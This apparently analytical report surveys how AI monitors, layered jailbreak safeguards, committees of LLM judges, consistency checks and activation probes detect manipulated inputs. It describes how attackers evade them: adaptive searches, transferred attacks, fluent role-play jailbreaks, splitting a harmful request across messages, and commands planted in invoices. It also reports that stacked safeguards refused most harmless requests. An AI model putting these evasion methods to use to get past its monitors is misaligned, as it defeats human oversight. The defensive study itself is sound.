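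*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar overlap on legal questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting gives no way to tell which one. None of these experiments involved an attacker, so they measure only the overlap that exists before anyone tries to exploit it.

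Models that have nothing in common can also err on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for all of them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. Suppose one in ten manipulated e-mails is hard, and each of two detectors misses 80% of the hard ones and 2.2% of the rest. Each detector then misses about 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both detectors miss about 6.4% of the e-mails, as they would at $\rho = 0.6$. Replacing one detector with a different design will not reduce this overlap unless different e-mails are hard for the new design.

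Attackers can add to the overlap by reusing attacks that have already worked. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) took attacks that had succeeded against one AI judge and tried them on others. Between openly available models, 50.5% to 62.6% of the attempts succeeded again, depending on the type of attack. When attacks that had worked on open models were tried on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the highest success rate was 35.2%. The blocking notes in Zanolini's payment experiment also transferred between models.

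### Seven safeguards around one model

People who advise stacking different safeguards usually assume that the safeguards miss different inputs. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this assumption on seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse. A jailbreak is also a manipulated input to the safeguard that screens it.

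Three of the safeguards were trained models: a guard model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or harmful, and two probes, which are small classifiers that read the protected model's representations. Two others checked the text of the prompt, one using the probability the protected model assigned to it and the other using a simple statistic of its tokens. The remaining two were a system prompt that encourages refusal and an aggregator that queries the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. In the full stack, any one safeguard could block a request.

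Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards mainly on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They chose it because its safety training is weak, so attacks would succeed often enough to measure. They ran an automated search three times against each safeguard to try to obtain harmful answers to 100 requests, and they gave the search the identity of the safeguard.

They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

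- **Shared vulnerability** is the extent to which the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker may write a new prompt for each one.
- **Joint failure on one input** is how often the same prompt gets past two safeguards, which is the quantity in the formula.
- **The residual of the stack** is how often an attacker who targets all the safeguards together succeeds.

Suppose an attacker gets the same request past a text filter with one prompt and past a guard model with another. Both safeguards missed the request, but each might have caught the prompt written for the other. Multiplying their separate bypass rates, or counting the requests that got past each of them, would therefore not show how often a single prompt gets past both.

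### Why diversity was hard to find

Two safeguards could be correlated simply because the search keeps succeeding on the same easy requests. To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search three times against the model with no safeguards. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. The search succeeded on about 74% of requests, so a correlation of 0.62 means that about 67 of 100 requests succeeded in both runs, compared with 55 if the runs had been unrelated.

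A correlation between two safeguards would have to exceed this level to be evidence that they share a particular weakness. Five of the 21 pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026, which is far less than the spread between the three control values. The pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646, which, without the control, would have looked like strong evidence of shared weaknesses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

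The safeguards fail on many of the same requests, so this negative result does not mean that they fail independently. But the experiment cannot show whether similarities between particular safeguards cause these shared failures, so a company could not use the correlations to choose which two to combine.

In the test on shared prompts, the filter for improbable text and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1.000 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both returned whatever the unprotected model answered. Without that explanation, the correlation would seem to show identical blind spots. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison, since a safeguard whose results match that model's has had no effect.

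The guard model provided most of the protection, blocking 786 of the 800 prompts. When the search targeted it directly, only 3% of attempts succeeded, compared with at least 65% for every other safeguard. But a second automated attacker, which worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard. Against every other safeguard, this second attacker did much worse than the original search. The guard's apparent strength therefore depended on which attacker the researchers used.

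### What the separate results failed to predict

A company can estimate the performance of a stack from tests of its members. For attacks, it counts the requests that got past every member separately. For false refusals, it counts the harmless requests that at least one member refused. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared these estimates with direct tests of the assembled stack:

| On Vicuna-7B | Estimated from the members | Measured |
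|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attacks, all seven safeguards | 2% | 2% |
| Successful attacks, six without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |
| Harmless requests refused, six without the guard model | 56% | 82% |

With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison. Without it, the six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, while the best of them let through 65% on its own. Four pairs of safeguards were also attacked directly, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

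The increase in refusals of harmless requests was much larger. The undefended model refused 8 of the 100 harmless requests, and the most restrictive single safeguard raised this to 39. If the seven safeguards had refused independently, the expected refusal rate would have been 81%. Because their refusals overlapped, the estimate fell to 60%, consistent with the formula for false alarms. But the assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. It also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests.

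The extra refusals came from interactions between the safeguards. The refusal prompt and the aggregator change what the protected model reads or how it answers, so later safeguards receive different material than they did when tested separately. Payment monitors that each read an unchanged copy of the invoice would not interact this way, so their combined false alarms should be closer to the estimate. The result applies more directly to pipelines where one component cleans or rewrites a record before the next one reads it.

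Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama 2, an open model of the same size that refuses much more readily. No attack got past the seven safeguards in 300 attempts, but the stack also refused every harmless request. With the guard removed, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with an estimate of 1.3%. Both models are old and small, and the study doesn't cover commands planted in records or the proprietary stacks around current models.

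### Committees of different models

Committees of AI judges have produced a much more encouraging result. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that committees of five to seven models with different architectures reduced the attack success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points. The thesis repeats measurements that Maloyan and Namiot published in 2025, with wider margins of error. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls committees the strongest mitigation identified in that earlier paper, but it does not replicate the finding.

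The judges evaluated answers, search results and code. An attack counted as successful if it moved a judge's score by at least two points or changed its choice between two answers. The committees took a majority vote on verdicts and the median of numerical scores. The strongest attack, an automated search, succeeded 39.4% of the time against committees of three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven.

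The reported reduction starts from the 73.8% success rate against Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable of the five judges that Maloyan and Namiot tested individually. The choice of baseline makes a large difference:

| Baseline | Attack success | Reduction with five models | Reduction with seven models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable judge | 73.8% | 47.0 points | 54.5 points |
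| Average of the five judges | 58.6% | 31.8 points | 39.3 points |
| Claude 3 Opus, the least vulnerable judge | 42.9% | 16.1 points | 23.6 points |

A company could get more than half of the reported improvement by replacing Gemma with Claude 3 Opus, without using a committee. The remaining gain is substantial and larger than the stated margins of error, but it requires about seven times as much computation as a single judge.

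### Does voting explain the improvement?

The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If $k$ judges err independently, $k$ is odd, and each is right with probability $r$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i}r^i(1-r)^{k-i}.$$

If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the committee grows if each judge's probability of being right, $r$, is above one half, but it approaches 0 if $r$ is below one half. A majority of seven independent judges as vulnerable as Gemma-3-4B would be wrong about 92% of the time. Maloyan recognises that the theorem does not cover the committee result, since the search fooled all three open models more often than not.

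Maloyan's alternative explanation is that an attack tailored to one model transfers only partially to the others, so the majority can outvote the target. The published transfer rates support this only in part. Suppose the search is tailored to Gemma-3-4B, the other four members are the other judges tested individually, and each successful attack transfers to them independently. At the reported transfer rates of 58.3% to open models and 35.2% to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the attack would succeed against at least three of the five judges in about 47% of attempts, which is higher than the 26.8% reported for five models.

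The makeup of the committees may explain some of this gap. Maloyan and Namiot evaluated five judges individually but used committees of seven, so the committees must have included repeated or additional models. The voting rule may also contribute. A decision required at least 60% agreement, and a four-to-three vote is only 57%. If such votes counted as failed attacks, the success rate against seven models would fall even when the attack had fooled a majority. In practice a person would have to review these cases, as Maloyan's procedure specifies.

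It is also uncertain whether different architectures cause the improvement. The 2025 paper describes mixed committees as significantly more robust than committees with one architecture, but the thesis calls the observations about single-family committees preliminary and says measuring the effect requires a separate study.

### Comparing the committees with the stacked safeguards

Much of the apparent disagreement with Alotaibi and Ahmed disappears when both results are measured against the best single member. The committee of seven gained 23.6 points over its best member, and the stack of six safeguards gained about seven. Alotaibi and Ahmed's negative result is also compatible with some benefit from combining safeguards, because correlated detectors can still catch some of each other's misses.

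The attacks probably explain part of the remaining difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed let the search target the assembled stack, so it could look for a prompt that passed every safeguard at once. Maloyan explains the committee result in terms of attacks tailored to one judge, which the search could query up to 1,000 times. An attacker who could query the whole committee would have reason to look for text that persuades most of its members, even if it works less well on any one of them, so the low success rate against the committee may not hold for such an attacker.

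The stacked safeguards and the committee also differed in the quality of their members. Most of the safeguards did almost nothing against the search, so there was little protection to combine. Every committee member reads the whole answer and can reach its own verdict, so a vote has more information to combine.

A majority vote makes different errors from a rule that lets any single monitor block a payment. If seven independent monitors each wrongly block 10% of correct payments, the single-monitor rule will stop 52% of correct payments, while a majority vote will stop about 0.3%. However, the majority vote will let through any bad payment that four of the seven approve. It also loses its advantage for correct payments when one note leads most of the monitors to block, a weakness that Zanolini's rule of counting sources addresses.

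## What can consistency checks catch?

A consistency check tests whether two things that should agree do agree. The residual test in a power grid compares meters with one another, and a car can compare its camera with its laser scanner. A monitor that has only one record can still test it by altering it slightly and checking whether its verdict changes, comparing it with earlier records, or checking whether the recorded event had the expected effects.

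### Feature squeezing

Adversarial examples for images often depend on fine detail that a person would not notice. Feature squeezing removes some of this detail and measures how much the model's prediction changes. One method reduces the colour depth, for instance by rounding every pixel of a greyscale image to black or white. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 0.5, changing a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 makes no difference after rounding. Another method blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to isolated pixels.

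Suppose a model gives an image a 90% probability of showing a stop sign and a 10% probability of showing a speed limit. After squeezing, the probabilities are 30% and 70%. The prediction has moved by

$$|0.9 - 0.3| + |0.1 - 0.7| = 1.2.$$

This score is 0 if the prediction stays the same, and 2 if the model switches from complete certainty in one label to complete certainty in another. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, applied several squeezers to each image and kept the highest score. They set the threshold using clean images only, aiming for a false alarm rate below 5%, and tested it on attacks that ignored the detector:

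| Images | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| Larger colour photographs (ImageNet) | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

A score of 1.2 would therefore raise an alarm on the small photographs but not on the larger ones. The thresholds for photographs are high because squeezing often changes a model's prediction on clean photographs too. On the small photographs, the detector caught only 21% of the successful attacks made with one of the oldest methods. Xu and colleagues suspect that this method makes changes too large for their squeezers to remove.

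An attacker who knows about the squeezing can look for an image that fools the model both before and after it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) evaded the combined detector for every image they tried, both digits and small photographs. On the photographs, their attack images scored lower on average than the clean originals (0.168 against 0.225), so a stricter threshold would not have helped much.

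The same attack succeeded 68% of the time when Xu and colleagues ran it against their digit detector, whose threshold was about a hundred times stricter than the one He and colleagues had faced. When they varied the rounding cut-off at random, the success rate fell to 17%, but it rose to 46.5% when the attacker took the randomness into account. Many of the attacking images were visibly distorted. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against the detector without randomness. All these figures are for digits, the easiest of the three cases.

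Researchers still use the method as a reference point. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes it as one of the most established detectors, but notes that attackers can avoid it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes it as a baseline, with a threshold that allows false alarms on 20% of clean training images.

### What altered copies add to a confidence score

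Running a model on several altered copies of an input takes several times as much compute as running it once, and the single run already gives a confidence score. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how much information the extra runs add beyond that score. They made six mild changes to each image (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and compression) and combined the share of copies that kept their label with the average change in confidence.

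When an attack changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, this consistency score separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The model's confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.37. A value below 0.5 means the model was usually more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones, so a monitor that treated low confidence as a warning would have done worse than chance.

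The result was the opposite for ordinary mistakes on clean images. Consistency was worse than confidence at identifying these in every family of models. In one family the AUROC was 0.057 lower, at 8 to 15 times the computation. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label. Let $\gamma$ be the margin between the highest raw score and the second highest, and let $\Delta$ be the list of amounts by which an alteration moves the raw scores. The alteration can change the label only if

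$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|.$$

If the two highest scores are 5 and 2, an alteration that moves every score by at most 1 cannot reverse their order. A large margin therefore predicts a stable label, and the confidence score already reflects the margin. Altered copies would add information to the confidence score only if the scores of wrong predictions moved further than those of right predictions with the same margin. They barely did, with an AUROC of 0.515. The copies are useful against an attack because it can give the wrong label a large margin that small changes remove.

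A stable prediction can still be wrong. Kalita and Singh found that models trained on retinal scans made many errors that persisted through all the alterations. A scanned invoice with a thief's account number would also pass a consistency check, because the number would still be readable after the scan was slightly blurred.

Kalita and Singh also tested the detector against an adaptive attacker, who looked for images whose labels stayed stable. This attacker could evade the detector but fooled the model much less often.

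### Voting over altered copies of a text

The best-known version for text is SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence against jailbreaks. As *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it, SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage $q$ of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. It then takes a vote on whether the answers are harmful and returns an answer that matches the result.

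Consistency checks work well against jailbreaks that add a string of characters found by automated search, because these strings tend to fail when slightly altered. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that presents SmoothLLM, reports that changing a small share of the characters often cut the jailbreaks' success rate more than tenfold.

The majority vote helps only if each copy is more likely than not to disable the attack, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. With 11 independent copies, most will disable the attack 98.8% of the time if each has an 80% chance of doing so, but only 1.2% of the time if each has a 20% chance.

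In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested attacks that aren't brittle. They collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, written in fluent language, for example as role play. The harmful request was in the meaning of the whole text, so a few misspellings did not remove it. The vote then tends to give the same result as the model would without any defence. In tests on six open models, they also found that changing characters could raise the attacks' success rate. One plausible reason is that a model recognises a harmful request less reliably when the text is misspelled.

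Pratap and colleagues also tested a method that deletes increasing amounts of text from the end of a prompt and flags the prompt if any shortened version looks harmful. The attacks succeeded equally often no matter how much it deleted. None of the attackers knew which defence they faced, so these failures did not require an adaptive attack.

Random changes to characters would cause a further problem in payment monitoring. Suppose an invoice contains a 22-character account number and the monitor changes each character with probability 10%. The number stays intact in only $0.9^{22}$, or about 10%, of the copies. In the other 90%, an honest invoice would appear to contradict the payment. The company could exempt account numbers and amounts from the changes, but then a forged number would also remain unchanged in every copy. Xu and colleagues mention a milder alteration for text, correcting the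 spelling before a filter for abusive comments reads it. This would undo deliberate misspellings but would not remove false statements written in correct English.

### Comparing an input with its past

Physical objects move continuously, which gives a monitor something to check. If a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ and its scanner takes a reading every $\Delta t$ seconds, the distance should shrink by the same amount each time. The car can flag an object if

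$$|d_t - (d_{t-1} - v\,\Delta t)| > \tau,$$

where $d_t$ is the latest distance, $d_{t-1}$ the previous one and $\tau$ the tolerance. At 20 metres per second and ten readings a second, an obstacle now 6 metres away should have been 8 metres away in the last reading and 10 metres away in the one before. A phantom that appears at 6 metres without having approached fails the check. However, a child who runs out from behind a parked van fails it too, so the car cannot simply ignore objects with no history.

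An attacker can also fake the earlier readings that a consistency check relies on. In their survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider a phantom car that first appears at medium range and then moves plausibly from one reading to the next. The targeted vehicle's tracking software, which links detections over time, treats the phantom as a continuous object. They judge that existing equipment can sustain such a phantom, though this judgment rests on expert analysis of published attacks rather than a measured miss rate.

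Tracking can even compensate for an attack that works only some of the time. Detectors sometimes miss real objects, so tracking software tolerates gaps. Suppose an attack produces the phantom in 90% of readings, independently each time. If the software required detections in all ten of ten readings, the phantom would pass about 35% of the time. If it required only seven, the phantom would pass almost 99% of the time. Making the software stricter to stop phantoms also makes it lose track of more real cars.

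A monitor can check a conversation over time in a similar way. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps a running total of suspicion, a standard method in quality control known as CUSUM. After message $i$ the total is

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i).$$

The increment $\ell_i$ is positive if the message resembles harmful conversations more than ordinary ones, and negative if it resembles ordinary ones more. The monitor stops the conversation when the total $G_i$ reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, three messages that each add 1 will stop the conversation, though none would alone. But if somebody divides a harmful request into questions that each look ordinary, every increment is negative and the total stays at zero. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the conversations in which a jailbreak succeeded.

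Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM to add up suspicion scores because the published design they were testing did not specify a method. For a given false alarm rate, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay, provided that harmful messages raise the total on average. The attacks broke that condition, so a better rule for when to raise an alarm would not have fixed the monitor. An attacker who gradually takes over a navigation receiver exploits the same weakness, since each small change is consistent with the one before.

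### Comparing an input with its setting

A scene also limits what a sensor could plausibly detect. A model that reports a boat on a motorway has probably made a mistake, whether or not anyone deceived it. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a detector of adversarial images, reports that checks on the coherence of a scene do better than purely statistical ones when an attack preserves the structure of the image. It adds that they often require a lot of computation, generalise poorly to other attacks and depend heavily on the kind of scene in the training data. For example, a check trained on city streets might flag a cow on a country road.

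*D2.2* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes early versions of several context checks from GuardAI, an EU-funded project on protecting AI in vehicles and drones. One check compares the output of an object detector, which draws a box around each thing it recognises, with that of a segmentation model, which labels every pixel in the same image. If the detector reports a pedestrian where the segmentation model finds only road, at least one is wrong. But both models read the same pixels, so a single altered image might mislead them both, just as an attack on one AI judge often works on another.

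GuardAI also matches a vehicle's ground-level camera view with satellite images to estimate the vehicle's position. This comparison is harder to defeat because someone who alters the camera's view does not control the satellite archive. It will cause its own false alarms wherever snow or new construction has changed the scene since the satellite image was taken.

### Measurement anomalies and mechanism anomalies

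When a monitor finds an inconsistency, it still has to work out whether the record is false or something unusual really happened. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, use cause and effect to distinguish the two. Let $X_j^*$ be the true value of a quantity and $X_j$ its readout. Normally,

$$X_j^* = f_j(\text{causes of } j,\; U_j) \quad \text{and} \quad X_j = X_j^*,$$

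where $f_j$ is the process that produces the quantity and $U_j$ is random variation. A measurement anomaly replaces only the readout $X_j$. The true value is unaffected, and so is everything that depends on it. A mechanism anomaly replaces the true value $X_j^*$, so its effects spread to later quantities.

Consider a tank with water flowing in at the top and out through a hole near the bottom. The inflow determines the level, and the level determines the outflow. Suppose the outflow in litres per second is $0.2\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the level in centimetres. With a steady inflow of 2 litres per second, the level settles at 100 cm, because $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. An operator might see these readings:

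| Inflow | Level | Outflow | Simplest explanation |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 | Everything is normal |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | The level readout is false |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | The level really is low, perhaps because of a leak |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | Either the outflow readout is false or something has just blocked the outlet |

In the second row, the inflow and outflow both imply a level of 100 cm, and only the level readout differs. In the third row, the outflow is exactly what a level of 25 cm would produce, so the low level has had a real effect.

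Other explanations require more failures. For example, the second row could also result from a leak combined with an outlet fault that happens to restore the outflow to 2. If failures are independent and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of both is one in a million. CALI, an algorithm by Suhr and colleagues, works on the same principle. It learns the normal relationships from data and assumes an additional failure only if that explains the readings sufficiently better.

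The fourth row is ambiguous because nothing in the table depends on the outflow. Suhr and colleagues prove that, in their model, no amount of data can separate the two kinds of anomaly at the end of a causal chain. The operator needs another reading, such as the level a few minutes later, which will rise if the outlet really is blocked.

Suhr and colleagues tested CALI on simulated data and on two real datasets into which they had inserted anomalies. One real dataset came from a laboratory light tunnel whose causal graph (a diagram of what affects what) is known. Given the correct graph, CALI identified 87 to 90% of the variables responsible for medium-strength anomalies. It also classified the type of anomaly better than a simple rule that checks whether later quantities look unusual, although the rule did about as well when the anomalies were extreme. The other dataset measured proteins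 in human cells. Its anomalies were weaker, and every method did poorly at locating them.

CALI needs a roughly correct causal graph. When Suhr and colleagues reversed 20 of the graph's links, the share of responsible variables that CALI found fell by 14 percentage points at medium strength. When the graph was learned from the tunnel data, only 11 to 14% of its links were correct. People who run a plant or a payment process can draw the graph instead, because they usually know which step causes which.

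Suhr and colleagues also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips from January 2015. One record gave a distance of 9.4 miles for a trip that lasted 12 seconds, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. The implied speed is more than three times that of sound, so CALI attributed the anomaly to the distance readout. It classified two $52 fares as mechanism anomalies, but $52 was the flat fare for John F. Kennedy airport, which doesn't depend on distance. It also classified as a mechanism anomaly a $220 fare for a trip of under a minute with no recorded distance. The tip and the total matched the fare, and Suhr and colleagues suggest it may have been fraudulent. They chose these examples from the cases in which CALI was most confident, so the examples illustrate the method but can't be used to estimate its error rate.

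The method assumes that readouts have no effects of their own, but they often do. If an automatic valve responds to the level readout, a false reading of 25 cm will open the valve and let in more water. The real level and the outflow will then change, so the measurement anomaly spreads like a mechanism anomaly. Similarly, an agent that trusts a forged invoice sends money to the thief's account, and the bank statement then shows the same account number as the invoice. To a monitor that reads both, the forgery looks like a real change in how the company pays its supplier.

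### Consistent lies and inconsistent honest data

CALI chooses the explanation with the fewest failures, which is reasonable when failures are accidental, but an attacker can cause two on purpose. Someone who controls both the level readout and the outflow readout can set them to 25 and 1, reproducing the third row of the table, and the operator will look for a leak that does not exist. Suhr and colleagues found that CALI still performed well when they inserted anomalies in pairs, but they chose the false values at random rather than to imitate a plausible event. As with the power-grid meters, a consistency check cannot detect false readings that fit another possible state.

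Genuine records are often inconsistent. The airport fares broke the normal relationship between distance and price for a legitimate reason, and when a supplier changes banks, its new account won't match its payment history. Adding more checks causes more false alarms, just as adding monitors does when any one of them can block a payment.

An attacker can easily pass a check that only compares parts of a record the attacker wrote. Checking that an invoice's lines add up to its total catches only careless forgers, because anyone can add them up before sending it. Fixed feature squeezing has a similar weakness, since an attacker with a copy of the model can squeeze the image too and see the result in advance. Secret randomness makes the attacker less certain of the result, as the fall from 68% to 17% showed, but the recovery to 46.5% suggests that it gives less protection than it first appears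 to.

Comparisons with something outside the attacker's control are harder to defeat. To get past a check on a supplier's payment history, a forger has to alter old bank records or pass off the thief's account as the supplier's new one. To fake a leak, an intruder needs access to the outflow meter as well as the level meter, though this adds no difficulty if one password opens both. To fake a car on the road, an attacker has to sustain the phantom for many readings while both vehicles are moving. A determined attacker could still meet any of these requirements.

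## Do manipulated inputs show in a model's internal representations?

When a monitor built on a language model reads a text, each layer of the model represents every token in its context as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand per token. A command planted in an invoice might cause the monitor to approve a payment but still produce activations that differ from those of an honest invoice. A detector that reads the activations could then catch the manipulation even though the monitor's verdict was wrong.

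Like any detector that reads only the record, one that uses the model's internal representations can't recognise a forged account number that looks ordinary, unless the model knows the supplier's real account. Planted commands and adversarial examples are more promising targets, because they only work if they affect the model's computation.

### Distance from clean data

A distance detector averages the representations of clean examples to get $\mu$, then flags any new input whose representation $h$ is too far from $\mu$.

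Ordinary distance is a poor measure here, because clean inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that among clean invoices the first number in the representation has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. An invoice that is 5 units from the average in the first number is unremarkable, while one that is 5 units away in the second is very unusual. Ordinary distance is 5 in both cases. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

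$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each number varies among clean inputs and which numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each number's difference from its average by that number's standard deviation, so the two invoices have distances of 0.5 and 5.

The formula also accounts for numbers that rise and fall together. If two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a standard deviation of 1, a representation that is 1 above average in both has a distance of about 1.0. If it is 1 above average in one and 1 below in the other, the distance is about 4.5, although neither number is unusual by itself.

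An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that misleads the model but whose representation stays close to the average for clean inputs. Honest but unusual inputs can also have representations far from that average.

### A linear probe and its margin

A linear probe learns from examples of both clean and manipulated inputs. It multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

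$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

Suppose $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $h = (3, 4)$. The score is $3 \times 3 + 4 \times 4 - 5 = 20$. If the probe flags every score above 0, it flags this input.

To evade the probe, an attacker has to bring the score down to 0. Moving the representation by one unit directly against $w$ lowers the score by the length of $w$, which is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The representation therefore has to move

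$$\frac{w \cdot h + b}{\|w\|} = \frac{20}{5} = 4$$

units to reach the threshold. This distance is the margin. The shortest route leads from $(3, 4)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the score is exactly 0.

Moving the representation in other directions may not change the score. Adding $(4, -3)$ moves it 5 units, further than the margin, but the score at $(7, 1)$ is still 20. The probe responds to only one direction among thousands, so an attacker can change the representation in that direction and leave the rest as it is, including whatever makes the attack work.

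### What makes a representation robust

An attacker can change only the input, so how hard the probe is to evade depends on both the margin and how far changes to the input can move the representation against $w$. A margin of 4 units offers no protection if rewording one sentence moves the representation 10 units, but it is ample if rewriting a whole page moves it only 1 unit.

Let $h(x)$ be the representation of a manipulated input $x$, and let $A(x)$ now be the set of rewrites of $x$ that still serve the attacker's purpose. The probe catches all of them if

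$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} w \cdot \big(h(x) - h(x')\big) < w \cdot h(x) + b.$$

In the example, every rewrite must therefore lower the score by less than 20. A representation is robust for a given detector if small changes to the input move it only slightly along the directions the detector uses. It also has to separate clean inputs from manipulated ones, because a model that gave every input the same representation would satisfy any limit on movement but be useless for detection.

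Nobody can check every possible rewrite of a text, so developers use adversarial training, which alternates between searching for damaging rewrites and adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the loss on them. Mądry and colleagues described this worst-case training for image models.

Developers can train the monitor's model in this way, so that attacks move its representations less, or they can train only the detector. If the detector is a linear probe, training it alone leaves the model's representations unchanged, so the probe can improve only by finding another direction $w$ in which attacks move the representation less. Such a direction may not exist.

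In latent adversarial training, the search changes the representation directly instead of the input. Moving the representation by a distance $r$ lowers a linear probe's score by at most $r\|w\|$. In the example, a movement of 3 units leaves a score of at least 5, while a movement of 5 units can lower it to −5. Training takes little compute because this formula gives the worst case, but the developer has to guess $r$ without knowing how far real text can move the representation.

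Searching over real text takes much more computation. If each search takes ten steps, and each step requires as much computation as an ordinary training update, training takes about eleven times as long. Even when the probe is tiny, the large model has to process every candidate text to produce the representation that the probe reads. Adversarially training the large model may also worsen its performance on clean inputs, and it changes the representations that existing detectors were trained to read.

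### Activation whitening under prompt injection

In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested a distance detector on conversations in which an AI assistant either followed or broke a company's written rules, such as a limit on discounts. Companies often can't access a commercial model's activations, so the researchers ran a separate open model over each finished conversation and took its representation of the last token.

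Whitening is a way of computing the Mahalanobis distance. It rescales the representation to

$$y = W(h - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1},$$

so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. The ordinary length of $y$ is then the Mahalanobis distance of $h$. Rachmil and colleagues kept only the 15 directions in which rule-following examples varied most. One advantage is that a small sample can describe 15 directions much better than several thousand, and they had only about 80 rule-following examples for each category of rules.

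They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{missed} + \text{false alarms}}.$$

A detector that catches 40 manipulated e-mails, misses 10 and raises 20 false alarms has an F1 score of 80/110, or about 73%. In a comparison using Qwen2.5-7B as the open model, whitening with 15 directions scored 82.2%, and the full Mahalanobis distance scored 67.2%.

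The prompt-injection test used Llama 3.1 8B as the open model and added a command meant to divert the evaluator from its task. The whitening detector's F1 score fell from 75.6% to 72.4%. Scores fell further for GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge (from 70.1% to 53.9%) and for DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to detect rule violations (from 73.1% to 57.7%).

The comparison favours whitening because the command was designed to change the evaluator's written answer, which the judge and DynaGuard depend on but the whitening detector doesn't use. Nobody adapted the attack to the detector, for example by looking for text that moves the last token's representation back towards the rule-following average. The result is good evidence that commands written for AI judges have a limited effect on this detector, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

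Distance detectors seem to work better than linear probes when examples of violations are scarce. Using Qwen3-8B as the open model and the same small set of examples, Rachmil and colleagues obtained 78.4% with whitening and 63.8% with their best linear probe. But changes in what counts as normal can make a distance detector less accurate. On 50 records of AI agents using airline booking tools, the detector ranked violations well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but its F1 score was only 67% with the original threshold. Resetting the threshold with about 14 labelled records raised the F1 score to 86%.

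### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

A probe trained on one kind of text can fail on another even if nobody is trying to evade it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read representations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This task differs from checking invoices, but a monitor looking for a planted command in a long record also has to find a short passage in a lot of harmless text.

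They trained most of their probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them very long. They then tested the probes on other material, including prompts of up to about a million tokens that consisted mostly of harmless code. The simplest probe, which scored each token and averaged the scores, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

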